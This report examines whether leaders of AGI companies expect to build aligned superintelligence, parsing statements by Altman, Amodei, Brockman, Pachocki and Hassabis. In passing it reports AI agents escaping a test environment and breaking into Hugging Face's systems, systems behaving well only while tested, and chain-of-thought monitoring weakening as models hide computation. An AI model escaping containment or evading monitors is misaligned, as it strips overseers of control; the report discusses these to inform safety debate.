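# Do the leaders of AGI projects expect to produce aligned superintelligence? What they say, what they do, and how to check

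## What it means to expect aligned superintelligence

Aligned superintelligence is artificial intelligence that greatly exceeds the best people in nearly every intellectual field and whose aims and behaviour fit what its developers, its users or humanity want. Several companies say they are building such a system or may soon do so. In this report, their leaders expect to succeed if they think success is more likely than not. Leaders often talk about their hopes and plans for the technology, and readers can easily mistake either for an expectation.

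### AGI, superintelligence and alignment

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual work, a lower bar than superintelligence. Mark Gubrud used the term in 1997 for systems that rival the human brain and could replace human intelligence almost anywhere in industry or war. According to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), Shane Legg, who later co-founded the AI laboratory DeepMind, coined the term independently in 2001.

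Later definitions of AGI use different criteria. OpenAI's 2018 Charter defines it as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". The company's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) describes it as AI "generally smarter than humans", which is close to superintelligence. *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) cites press reports that OpenAI and its investor Microsoft agreed by contract to define AGI as systems able to generate at least $100 billion in profits. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as AI that matches the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult across ten cognitive domains. By that definition, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%.

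A claim about AGI can be true under one definition and false under another. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) examines the claim that current systems are already AGI because they beat a well-educated adult at many separate tasks. It concludes that whether this is true depends materially on which family of definitions is used. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, notes that definitions vary from source to source. A leader who promises aligned AGI may mean something like a very capable office worker, in which case they have made no claim about superintelligence.

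Superintelligence has a more consistent meaning, at least among technical people. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) describes it as future systems "dramatically more capable than even AGI". How far above human ability a system must be remains vague, which will matter below.

An AI system is aligned if its aims and behaviour fit what people want. Singh, in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, describes the problem as making sure that systems continue to follow human intentions as their capabilities increase. Whose intentions they should follow is a separate question. A model that faithfully serves a criminal developer is aligned with what the developer wants but badly misaligned with what other people want.

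Alignment also differs from control, which is people's ability to stop or correct a system whatever its aims are. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a post of 30 November 2026, says that even a perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. Conversely, people might manage to contain a misaligned system. A leader can therefore be confident of alignment without being confident of control, or the reverse.

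### Which companies, and which people

An AGI project here means a company that says it intends to build AGI or superintelligence. Anthony Aguirre, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of AI, used a similar test to list such companies and their leaders. His list includes OpenAI under Sam Altman, Google DeepMind under Demis Hassabis and Anthropic under Dario Amodei, although Amodei dislikes the term AGI. Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* (2025) reports that the Chinese company DeepSeek also has AGI as its main goal. *Superintelligence can result in catastrophic risks, warns OpenAI* (Das, 2025) lists two teams with "superintelligence" in their names, Meta's Superintelligence Labs under Alexandr Wang and a Microsoft team under Mustafa Suleyman.

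The test is a company's stated purpose, so only some young companies qualify. Safe Superintelligence Inc, which OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever founded in 2024, advertises "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", as Singh notes. Thinking Machines Lab, which OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati founded, says it wants to build AI that extends human will and judgement. It would not qualify on that statement alone.

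The frontier developers, meaning the companies that train models at or near the highest current capability, form a separate list. A fair working version is the nine leading developers whose safety practices outside reviewers graded for the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute also sent all nine a survey, but four of them (Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and Elon Musk's xAI) did not respond, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), so outsiders have less information about those four.

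The leaders are the people with real say over whether a company builds and releases a system, including chief executives and founders. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Extreme Risk Transparency & Engagement* (2025), an earlier review of how openly companies discuss extreme risks, also included chief operating officers and chief scientists. That seems right, since a chief scientist may know more than the chief executive about whether alignment research is working. The drawback is that the leaders of a single company may not agree. At Google, for example, they would include Sundar Pichai, who runs the parent company, as well as Hassabis, Legg and DeepMind's chief operating officer Lila Ibrahim.

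A company's position is weak evidence of any one person's belief. OpenAI's *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) is credited only to the company. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the November 2026 post on human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). That post is better evidence of what the two men think, though it is still a public document with a public purpose.

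### Five attitudes

People who discuss what AI leaders believe often run together five attitudes toward aligned superintelligence. An invented chief executive could express them as follows.

- Wanting it: "I would love to see a superintelligence that cares about people as much as we do."
- Aiming at it: "This company exists to build superintelligence and to align it."
- Thinking it possible: "I know of no law of nature that rules out an aligned superintelligence."
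- Expecting it on a condition: "If we get five more years for safety research, the superintelligence we build will be aligned."
- Expecting it outright: "More likely than not, this company will build a superintelligence that is aligned and stays aligned."

Only the last sentence is a claim that the outcome is more likely than not. A person can consistently say the first four while giving aligned superintelligence a one in ten chance. Drug company teams often want a compound to cure a disease, think it might, and spend years on it, while knowing that most compounds fail.

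Aiming is the attitude outsiders most easily mistake for expectation, because companies write their aims into their founding documents and even their names. OpenAI's Charter commits the company to "attempt to directly build safe and beneficial AGI", but it also counts the mission as fulfilled if OpenAI's work helps others to do so. OpenAI therefore plainly allowed for the chance that someone else would build it. Microsoft calls its goal "humanist superintelligence", which covers only systems that work in the service of people, as Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* explains. Because that name includes the good outcome, a reader can mistake the goal for a prediction.

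When a leader's confidence is conditional, her overall expectation also depends on how likely she thinks the condition is and what she expects without it. Suppose the invented executive puts the chance of getting those five years at 30%, and the chance of aligned superintelligence at 90% with them and 20% without them. Her overall probability is 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.2, or 41%. She would sound very confident in an interview about the five years, but she does not expect aligned superintelligence. Some conditions also make a claim trivial. "If we solve alignment, our superintelligence will be aligned" is true whatever the speaker believes about the odds.

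Two other kinds of statement can be mistaken for expectations. The first is a rule, such as the one in OpenAI's 2025 post that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. That is a standard for conduct, not a prediction that anyone will meet it. The second uses "expect" to mean "require." A manager who "expects" staff to arrive on time may know that half of them will be late, and an executive who "expects" the company's models to be safe may mean it the same way.

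### The parts of the claim

The outright claim has three parts: the project reaches superintelligence, the system is aligned when it gets there, and the alignment lasts as the system grows more capable. The probability of the whole is a product:

P(aligned superintelligence) = P(built) × P(aligned, if built) × P(stays aligned, if built and aligned)

The multiplication does not require the parts to be independent, since each factor after the first already assumes the ones before it.

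Suppose a leader thinks her company has a 50% chance of building superintelligence, and that if it does, the superintelligence has a 70% chance of being aligned and staying aligned. The chance that the company produces aligned superintelligence is then 0.5 × 0.7, or 35%. She doesn't expect that outcome, even though she thinks any superintelligence her company built would probably be aligned. To put its chance above 50% while keeping her 70%, she would need to think the company had more than about a 71% chance of building superintelligence.

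The other 65% is made up of a 50% chance that her company never builds superintelligence and a 15% chance that it builds a misaligned one. So we can't get her answer by subtracting her p(doom), a person's stated probability that AI causes human extinction or a comparable catastrophe, from 100%. If she thought that only her own company's misaligned system could cause a catastrophe, and that it always would, her p(doom) would be 15%, and subtracting it would give 85% instead of 35%. Her 35% also covers only her own company. She might think it quite likely that another company will build aligned superintelligence.

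If the 70% covers only the moment of completion, the third part lowers the figure further. Suppose the system goes through ten major upgrades, perhaps with the AI doing much of the work, and each has a 97% chance of preserving the previous version's alignment. The chance that all ten do so is 0.97 to the tenth power, or about 74%, which reduces the leader's 35% to about 26%. These figures are invented, but they illustrate how someone can be nearly certain about each step and still doubt that the final system will be aligned.

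A leader who says "We will probably build it, and it will probably be aligned" may sound as if they expect aligned superintelligence, even if their own estimates make it less likely than not. If each "probably" means 60%, the chance of both is 36%.

The middle factor, the probability of alignment given construction, can also mislead. A leader who would refuse to finish a superintelligence without strong evidence of its alignment would put this probability high, maybe at 95%, because she expects to stop in the bad cases. The number reflects her willingness to stop, and an outsider can infer little from it about her view of alignment research, which could be bleak. OpenAI states roughly this kind of policy in its November 2026 post, saying it would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control. Someone who believed the company would keep to the policy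 could reasonably assign a high probability to alignment given construction and a low overall probability to OpenAI producing aligned superintelligence.

A statement often addresses only one of the parts. Raj (2026), in *Superintelligence is arriving*, reports Wang's prediction that AI will vastly outperform the best humans, which concerns capability and leaves alignment open. It can be unclear whether even the head of a leading company expects superintelligence. A post on the forum LessWrong, *dario probably doesn't believe in superintelligence*, set off an argument about whether Amodei does, and part of the trouble was that the disputants had not agreed on what the word meant. The post used it to mean a technology that would bring advanced nanotechnology and Dyson spheres (structures built around a star to capture its energy). A leader could assign a 90% probability to AI that outperforms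 every scientist and a 10% probability to AI that brings about those technologies.

### Why "safe" today is no forecast

Developers regularly describe their current models as safe, usually meaning that the models refuse dangerous requests, do well in tests and have caused no serious harm in use. This may have little bearing on superintelligence, because these judgements rely on people being able to understand and check what a model does. Testers read its answers and look for mistakes, and engineers can withdraw it if it misbehaves. A system far more capable than its testers could make errors they cannot recognise, or behave well only while being tested. Singh adds that, even for ordinary models, testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that no significant ones remain.

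OpenAI itself has distinguished the safety of current models from the safety of superintelligence. In *Governance of superintelligence*, the company judged the risks of 2023 systems to be in line with those of other internet technologies, but called the safety of superintelligence an open research question. In its 2025 post, it wrote that aligning and controlling such systems "requires more technical work". According to the November 2026 post, models have also become harder to monitor as they have grown more capable, which, if anything, makes the safety of current models weaker evidence that later ones will be safe.

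A change in official US vocabulary has made the mistake easier since the autumn of 2026. On 29 September, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and the order gives the new term the same coverage as the existing legal definition of AI, as MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’* reports. That definition covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people set, according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*, so a spam filter would probably qualify. The technical meaning is far narrower. Jean-Pierre Dubé, a marketing professor quoted in TechCentral.ie's *Trump signs executive order banning the term 'AI' in favour of 'SI'*, uses the word only for an intellect far better than people at nearly every kind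 of thinking that matters to them.

Some executives have followed the government in calling AI "super intelligence". Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Musk both did so on their next earnings calls, while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept the old term, according to Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. So an executive who says "our super intelligence is safe" in late 2026 may be talking about a chatbot. The date and the speaker's usual wording help show which sense they mean.

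### A belief held and a belief justified

Whether a leader expects aligned superintelligence is a separate question from whether that expectation is justified. *The ‘Oppenheimer Moment’ That Looms Over Today’s AI Leaders* (Pillay, 2025) quotes the physicist Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, who told TIME he fears some leaders are "falling prey to wishful thinking" in believing that they will be able to control superintelligence. Tegmark questions whether the belief is justified but assumes that these leaders hold it. Someone else might doubt that they do, since a leader could privately think the odds of success are poor and carry on because a rival would otherwise build superintelligence first.

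The two questions call for different evidence. A leader's public and private statements, the odds they have given and their actions are all evidence of whether they hold the belief. Whether the belief is justified depends on the state of alignment research, so even a perfect record of the leader's thoughts would not settle it. A strong technical case against the belief also doesn't show that the leader lacks it, since intelligent people fairly often hold badly supported beliefs about their own projects.

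The main question is whether leaders expect to produce aligned superintelligence. Technical evidence can still help answer it, because a leader who has read the company's own discouraging test results is a little less likely to be confident than one who has not.

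## What the leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic have expressed confidence that AI can go well. Both usually attach conditions, and it is often unclear whether they mean superintelligence or the next few generations of models.

### Altman's statements before September 2026

In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI, Altman published a two-part blog post on why people should fear and regulate superintelligence, according to The Algorithmic Bridge's *Superintelligence* (2023). The essay argues that he was sincere because he had nothing at stake at the time. If so, he mostly feared superintelligence in 2015.

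In early 2023, Altman told an interviewer that the bad case was "like lights out for all of us", according to *Transcript of Sam Altman's interview touching on AI safety*. He said he would like to see much more alignment work, but he gave no odds of a good or bad outcome. That May, he, Brockman and Sutskever said three things would give people "a good chance" of getting through the arrival of superintelligence: coordination among the leading developers, an international inspectorate like the one for nuclear energy, and the technical ability to make a superintelligence safe. Their confidence was conditional and fairly weak, since "a good chance" need not mean more than 50%. One form of coordination OpenAI suggested was an agreed yearly limit on the growth of frontier capabilities, an early version of the 2026 slowdown proposals.

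Altman's 2025 interviews contain little that amounts to a forecast. *Sam Altman reveals his fears for humanity* (Lichtenberg, 2025) quotes him telling the podcaster Theo Von that July, "No one knows what happens next." When Von asked about his fears, Altman described GPT-5 doing something he couldn't do, and then the mental health of heavy users. *On Altman's Interview With Theo Von* criticizes him for leaving out loss of control and existential risk. In October he told the economist Tyler Cowen that he worried more about AI persuading people by accident than about AI taking over on purpose (*Sam Altman on Trust, Persuasion, and the Future of Intelligence*, Conversations with Tyler). That ranking is compatible with almost any odds of alignment succeeding. He might fear a takeover less because he expects alignment to work, or because he thinks accidental persuasion will do its damage sooner.

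In *Our principles* (April 2026), Altman described a future of widespread flourishing and then warned that "this outcome is not guaranteed". His next sentence is about who will hold power, so the doubt he expressed there was about politics rather than alignment. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* summarises his central premise as a choice between a few companies controlling superintelligence and people in general sharing that power.

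OpenAI's *Built for broad benefit*, a June 2026 essay by Altman and the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, is more useful because it includes both a rule about safety and a hedged forecast about capability. The two men wrote that powerful systems "must remain safe, aligned with human intent, and subject to human control". They also gave an "internal belief" about AI research. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says entirely automating everything is not the future we want*, they believe that by March 2028, AI systems working with OpenAI's own researchers may be doing a significant fraction of the company's research. Altman and Pachocki called themselves optimistic about AI because it can expand human capability and prosperity, so their stated optimism was about its benefits.

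Altman's older statements deserve less weight than his recent ones, partly by his own account. In a New Yorker profile that spring, he said some people want a leader who is absolutely sure of what he thinks and sticks with it, but that things in his field change extremely quickly. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* quotes that passage and his better-known remark that his "vibes don't really fit" with much traditional AI safety work. He was explaining why safety researchers had left OpenAI, so the remark is weak evidence of how likely he thinks alignment is.

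### "Very confident" and "not solved"

On 15 September 2026, Altman appeared with Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, at the Dreamforce conference in San Francisco. He said he was "very confident in our company's ability – our industry's ability – to do this safely", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s Sam Altman ‘confident’ industry can police AI safety*. TechRadar's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says ‘the world is right to be afraid’* (2026) quotes him more fully, including the line "we will get it right, by the way". This is about as close as Altman came in 2026 to saying outright that he expected success. The fear in TechRadar's headline was about AI companies gaining too much power.

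Three weeks later he seemed to say something quite different. Mint, an Indian business newspaper, quoted him as telling Fortune "We have not solved alignment" and "I believe no lab has solved alignment". He added that he gets nervous when he hears rumours that people think they have solved it well enough to keep training because "their model is a nice guy".

Altman said that no lab had solved alignment four days before he said he was very confident, so a loss of confidence between September and October cannot explain the difference. Mint was reporting on *Can superintelligence ever be controlled?*, a magazine feature by Fortune's editor-in-chief, Shontell (2026), which came out on 5 October. She had interviewed Altman on Friday 11 September, according to her article *Sam Altman addresses AI doomsday fears in new interview* (Shontell, 2026), published the next day. Fortune's *Will AI ever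 attain consciousness?* (2026) traces the "nice guy" remark to that recorded interview.

Altman might have used "to do this safely" to mean that alignment is unsolved today but that researchers will solve it in time. His statements would then be consistent, and he would expect alignment to succeed, at least for whatever systems "this" covers. They would contradict each other if he meant that OpenAI already knew how to align a superintelligence, but he can hardly have meant that, given what he had just told Shontell.

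He might instead have meant that the companies will behave well, which includes holding back any system they cannot show to be safe. In that case, he could be very confident of safety while doubting that alignment research will succeed, because OpenAI would not build the system if the research failed.

Most of what Altman said that month fits better with reading him as talking about how companies act. At Dreamforce, he went on to say that the world should trust OpenAI to "do the right thing". In the Fortune interview, he said OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible safety case, meaning a structured, evidence-backed argument that people can control and monitor the model and that it is aligned with human intent (Fortune, *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns*, 2026). He said he would be happy to tell investors that the company was acting against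 their financial interest for the good of humanity. When Shontell asked about a 10% risk of extinction, he again spoke about what companies can do, replying that they must act so as not to take such risks, "and I believe we can" (The Indian Express, *OpenAI will not go public in 2026, says Sam Altman*, 2026).

The day before Dreamforce, Altman wrote on X that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and called this unacceptable. Attack of the Fanboy's *Sam Altman Warns AI Could 'Lose Control' or Concentrate Power* reports that he also wanted alignment to keep pace with capabilities. It adds that he wanted developers to write explicit safety cases before large runs of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Later in September, he told the United Nations Security Council that developers should not train a system unless they can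 make a strong case that it will stay under human control, according to The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman*.

The research reading also has some support. Mint reported that Altman told Fortune he believes people can keep control even as AI approaches superintelligence. He was claiming only that this is possible, but even that is fairly ambitious. He also said that alignment needs continued work as capabilities advance and can't be solved once and then set aside. Fortune's November feature quotes him asking whose values a system should be aligned to, and what happens if parts of humanity disagree. If he thinks of alignment as work that never ends, then "we have not solved alignment" is less of an admission than it sounds, because he might say the same after ten successful years.

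Altman probably used "safely" to mean without catastrophe or loss of control. In October he told POLITICO that the world should accept that some bad things will happen in exchange for the technology's benefits. He called it an unacceptable bargain to wait until developers can prevent every cyberattack, fraud or misuse, according to ynet's *דברים רעים יקרו, צריך להשלים עם זה*, a report in Hebrew. The Straits Times' paraphrase, "without significant harm to people at large", roughly fits this reading, but the wording is the reporter's.

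The Dreamforce remark is best classed as an outright expectation that the industry will avoid disaster. It does not show that Altman expects aligned superintelligence, because the industry could also avoid disaster by never building superintelligence. He was also speaking on stage at a software company's conference, where a chief executive has good reason to reassure people. His comments to Fortune about alignment were less convenient for OpenAI and are perhaps more credible for that reason, although he was also criticizing unnamed rivals.

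### OpenAI's proposal to limit superintelligence

In early November Altman wrote that people "should not cede control of the future to superintelligence", and that this requirement "should ultimately constrain AI progress", The Tribune reported. On 22 November Pachocki published an essay on how such a constraint might work. He called on developers to agree on shared measures of AI progress and on the improvements in monitoring they would need before crossing each threshold, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Someone could propose these conditions for going ahead whether they expected developers to pass every threshold on schedule or to get stuck at the first.

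In their post of 30 November, Altman and Brockman build on Pachocki's essay and propose two principles for the whole industry. The first is that there should be limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people. These limits should change over time, and can rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as people become more capable. The second is that a developer should pass each new capability threshold only after demonstrating adequate safeguards.

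Thresholds of this sort need a common measure of capability, and Altman and Brockman suggest perplexity, used alongside other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text. The tester gives the model a passage one piece at a time and records the probability it assigned to each piece that actually came next. For a passage of N pieces with recorded probabilities p₁ to p_N:

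perplexity = exp( −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) / N )

A model that gives every correct piece of text a probability of 1 in 20 has a perplexity of 20, as if it were guessing among twenty equally likely options. A better model might give each correct piece a probability of 1 in 10, for a perplexity of 10. The post calls perplexity OpenAI's closest approximation of a model's IQ, according to NDTV Profit, and the company has decided to publish its own progress on the measure even though the figures are commercially sensitive. To compare two companies' models fairly, testers would need to use the same text, because some text is much easier to predict.

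Perplexity measures a model's capability, not its aims, so a model inclined to deceive its developers could have an excellent score. Under the proposal, developers would use perplexity to tell when they had reached a threshold, but they would need other evidence that it was safe to go further. For the first threshold, Altman and Brockman want that evidence to be about monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing and why.

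Developers currently rely a good deal on chain-of-thought monitoring, in which people read the reasoning a model writes out as it works on a problem. In a November interview alongside Altman, Brockman said this may become less effective as advanced models do more of their computation without writing it down, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*. If he is right, the industry's main monitoring method will get weaker just as developers need stronger monitoring to pass the first threshold. He did not say whether he expects researchers to find a replacement in time.

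Altman and Brockman think people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system, so they seem to have in mind a superintelligence that is smarter than people by a limited amount. OpenAI still calls this superintelligence. The post argues that keeping people in control is a reason both to keep building AI and to limit it. Nobody has yet set the limits that would determine how far such a system would exceed the best people.

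Altman's own post on X that day contains a hint of optimism about alignment. He wrote that monitorability and alignment would limit progress "in the immediate term", but that "soon society will have to decide" how much smarter than people AI should become. Society would face that decision soon only if developers could build much smarter systems that met the safety conditions. So he may think that alignment will soon stop being the main obstacle. But this is a lot to infer from one post, and he may have meant only that both limits will apply at once.

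In the post's best-known sentence, Altman and Brockman say they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control. They state this preference without estimating how likely either outcome is, and they could hold it while fully expecting to build superintelligence and keep control. They also had a commercial reason to ask other developers for the same commitment. OpenAI had paused some of its training in September at what it called a real competitive cost, and common standards would allow it to be cautious without falling behind.

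In the November interview, Altman came closer to a forecast when he said it would be "very bad" if the world and the AI companies treated the next four years as they had treated the last four. This forecast is conditional, so it doesn't show whether he expects the industry to change enough, though his confidence at Dreamforce suggests that in September he did. He and Brockman also strongly disagreed with gradually handing control to AI, and Altman said that preventing it would mean taking account of competitive pressure and of both accidental and deliberate transfers of control.

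### Amodei on prevailing and on slowing down

Amodei's statements are easier to interpret than Altman's because he makes most of them in long essays. *The Adolescence of Technology* (Amodei, January 2026) compares the arrival of very capable AI to a dangerous adolescence that humanity has to survive. In it, Amodei wrote, "I believe deeply in our ability to prevail", but also that it is "deeply unclear" whether our social, political and technological systems are mature enough to handle so much power. These statements are consistent if he meant that people can succeed but might not. In terms of the five attitudes, he thought success was possible and badly wanted it.

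Two other passages in the essay could mislead a reader looking for Amodei's odds. He called the belief that doom is inevitable false and self-fulfilling, but a person can reject inevitability and still think doom likely. He also wrote that the risks he was about to describe might never materialise, and that nothing in the essay was meant to communicate "certainty or even likelihood". He didn't say there whether he thought disaster was likely or unlikely.

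The essay also describes how Anthropic tries to align its model, Claude. The company has written a constitution that encourages Claude to think of itself as an ethical, balanced and thoughtful person. Fortune's November feature placed this passage next to Altman's "nice guy" remark, under the question of whether people can align AI with human values. Amodei describes a method and Altman warns against trusting its apparent results too soon, but neither answers the question in these excerpts. They weren't avoiding it, because Fortune took both excerpts from things they had said elsewhere.

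In January Amodei favoured limited rules and thought that stronger action would need stronger evidence of danger, which by September he believed he had seen. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly that summer, because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second is that in July, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei argued that a more capable swarm of agents with similar misalignment could have caused catastrophic damage. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might be able to take over the entire internet with a network of hijacked machines.

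He proposed pacing, which means slowing the growth of capabilities without halting it, so that companies have time to align their models and outside evaluators can confirm that they have done so. He set out three steps: placing outside evaluators inside each company, setting common safety standards and limits on the pace of progress among companies in democracies, and trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments. He said that if slowing down bought "even an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability, and developers used the time to advance alignment, they "could greatly reduce the risk that something goes seriously wrong".

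The size of the reduction matters less than the risk that remains. If pacing cut the risk by half, a leader who started at 30% would end at 15% and would expect things to go well. One who started at 90% would have thought disaster very likely before the slowdown, and would still put the risk at 45% after it. Either leader could have written Amodei's sentence, because his argument is about how much pacing would help and didn't require him to state his starting risk.

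The argument also depends on how much researchers can learn from current models. Amodei wrote that a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or act coherently in the world. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria. He now considers the models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how AI can go right or wrong. His optimism about an extra year or two probably depends mostly on this view. The extra time should be very valuable if current models fail in much the same ways as far more capable ones would. But if superintelligence brings new kinds of failure, researchers could use the time well on today's models and still be unprepared.

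### "I believe it is possible to build AI safely"

In November, Amodei (2026) gave three reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* why stopping or pausing AI development would be infeasible and undesirable: authoritarian states must not build AI first, AI has great benefits, and "I believe it is possible to build AI safely". He added in brackets that if "we" ever came to believe differently, "we would stop".

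Taken literally, "it is possible to" expresses only the third of the five attitudes, but people often use it to mean that something is practicable. Amodei probably meant something closer to that, because earlier in the essay he wrote that risks can never be precisely zero but "with the right choices, we can make them very small". This makes his view a quite strong form of conditional confidence.

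He said he puts it this way because the people who build and govern AI can change the risk, so he objects to picturing AI development as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed probability of disaster. In his view, the chance of losing control depends on how carefully developers train a model, how well they can look inside it, and whether they are willing, or required, to hold it back when something looks wrong. The chance of misuse depends on what safeguards they build and how they test them. He also thinks well-directed AI systems will be among the best defences against carelessly built ones.

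Many of these choices belong to governments and other companies. The main proposal of the November essay is legislation built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Governments would have to pass these laws, and other companies would have to obey them. Amodei hopes to influence those companies through what he calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practices attract talented staff and pressure rivals to match them. He says this works better when Anthropic leads, but admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

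As with the invented executive's five years of research, Amodei's estimate of the overall risk depends on how likely he thinks the condition is, in this case that everyone makes the right choices. Suppose, for illustration, that he put the risk of disaster at 2% if they do and 40% if they don't. His overall estimate would be 21% if he thought the right choices had an even chance, and about 36% if he gave them a 10% chance. In both cases he could truthfully call the risk "very small" if everyone makes the right choices, so readers can't work out his overall estimate from his essay.

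The promise to stop has a similar gap. Read literally, it commits Anthropic to stop only if its leaders conclude that safe AI is impossible, and people rarely conclude that about anything they are working hard on. An executive who put the chance of safe AI at 15% could carry on without breaking the promise. Amodei may have meant that Anthropic would stop once it no longer expected to succeed, which would be far more demanding, but he didn't write that. When he made the promise, he also didn't say what evidence would change his mind, or who besides Anthropic's own leaders would judge it.

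Still, if Amodei's promise is sincere, the fact that Anthropic is still building AI is evidence that its leaders think safety is achievable, though not that they think it is likely. Of his three reasons for continuing, he singles out achievable safety as the one without which Anthropic would stop, even though authoritarian states would still be building AI and the benefits would be as attractive as ever. So he is not claiming that the race alone justifies Anthropic's work.

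Amodei calls stopping infeasible and promises to stop in the same sentence. He probably thinks that nobody can halt the whole field, but that a single company can always halt itself. This matters for interpreting Anthropic's founding argument, which he repeats in the essay. He says that a careful company can reduce the overall risk from AI compared with a world without that company. Someone could accept this and still think a good outcome unlikely with or without the company. If Anthropic's work raised the chance of a good outcome from 20% to 30%, it would be extremely valuable, but failure would still be more likely than success.

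### Whether Amodei means superintelligence

Amodei's sentence about safety refers simply to "AI". The term he defines in *The Adolescence of Technology* is "powerful AI", which he thought in January might be only one or two years away, though it could take considerably longer. By this he means a system with the following properties:

- It is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, including biology, mathematics, engineering and writing.
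- It can use a computer as a remote worker does, with more skill than the most capable people in the world.
- It can work by itself for hours, days or weeks on a task, asking for clarification when necessary.
- It can run as millions of copies, each taking in information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

He summarises this as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". This is well beyond AGI, but whether it is superintelligence depends on whether one counts a single copy or all of them. One copy might be only somewhat better than the best scientist in each field, and a superintelligence would have to be much better. Millions of copies working together at many times human speed would probably qualify.

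The definition sets only a minimum, so it doesn't cover what happens when powerful AI builds something better. In September Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement, if left unchecked, could outrun people's ability to understand and control AI, and that developers must pursue it "very carefully, if at all". In November he proposed speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. His confidence therefore applies most clearly to powerful AI that people develop at a controlled pace. It would be a stretch to read "it is possible to build AI safely" as a statement about a system that had improved itself far beyond that level. The LessWrong argument over his beliefs is about that kind of system.

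### What each leader has affirmed

Altman and Amodei have each said that their company would stop building in certain circumstances. Altman has predicted success more directly than Amodei, who has been more specific about what it requires. Brockman and Pachocki have mainly described the problems and the conditions.

| Leader | Affirmed | Affirmed on a condition | Left unsaid in these statements |
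|---|---|---|---|
| Altman | The industry will develop AI safely, although no lab has solved alignment. | Things will go very badly if the next four years resemble the last four. | Whether OpenAI will more likely align a superintelligence or decide not to build one. |
| Brockman | Monitoring gets harder as models grow more capable, and even aligned AI may be beyond control. | Developers may pass a capability threshold once they demonstrate adequate safeguards. | Whether he expects the safeguards to be ready. |
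| Pachocki | AI may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research by March 2028. | Developers may cross each threshold once they have made agreed improvements in monitoring. | How likely those improvements are. |
| Amodei | People can build AI safely. | The right choices would make the risks very small, and an extra year or two of alignment work would greatly reduce them. | How likely people are to make those choices, and whether his confidence extends beyond powerful AI. |

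## What the leaders of other AI companies have said

Leaders of the other AI companies talk much more about when very capable AI will arrive and what it should be for than about whether anyone will manage to align it. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta comes closest to predicting success, but he uses "alignment" in an unusual sense.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis stopped running Google DeepMind day to day in August 2026, in a restructuring that followed model delays and a string of departures, according to Nolan's *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (2026). He is now chairman of the laboratory and chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet. Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the chief technology officer, runs the laboratory. Shane Legg is still its chief AGI scientist and leads its technical safety teams, according to Observer's *Google DeepMind’s 3 Founders Are Now Shaping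 A.I. From Very Different Posts* (2026).

Hassabis says his goal is AGI, which he defines as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. He expects it within two to three years, having said three to five earlier in 2026, according to Mint's *Why AI’s deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*. He also described safety as a goal, telling the interviewer that winning means "helping humanity steward AGI into the world safely and securely".

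Infobae's *Google pide un marco regulatorio global para prevenir desastres* (2026) quotes him as saying that people will look back on the present as the dawn of the singularity, a hypothetical period in which AI improves so fast that the future becomes very hard to predict. So he probably expects AI to pass the human level and become something like superintelligence, though he doesn't name that as an aim in these interviews.

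When Mint asked him whether AI could cure cancer, he said, "I see hard things, but not impossible things." The remark could easily be mistaken for a forecast about alignment.

His statements about the risks are balanced, and vague enough to fit almost any odds of success. He told Mint that "it's not all disaster, and it's not all nirvana", and that people who lack a solution to a problem probably need to work harder. In September he said that Amodei's essay on pacing pointed in the right direction. He also said, according to Infobae, that nobody knows for certain what will happen next and that even experts disagree.

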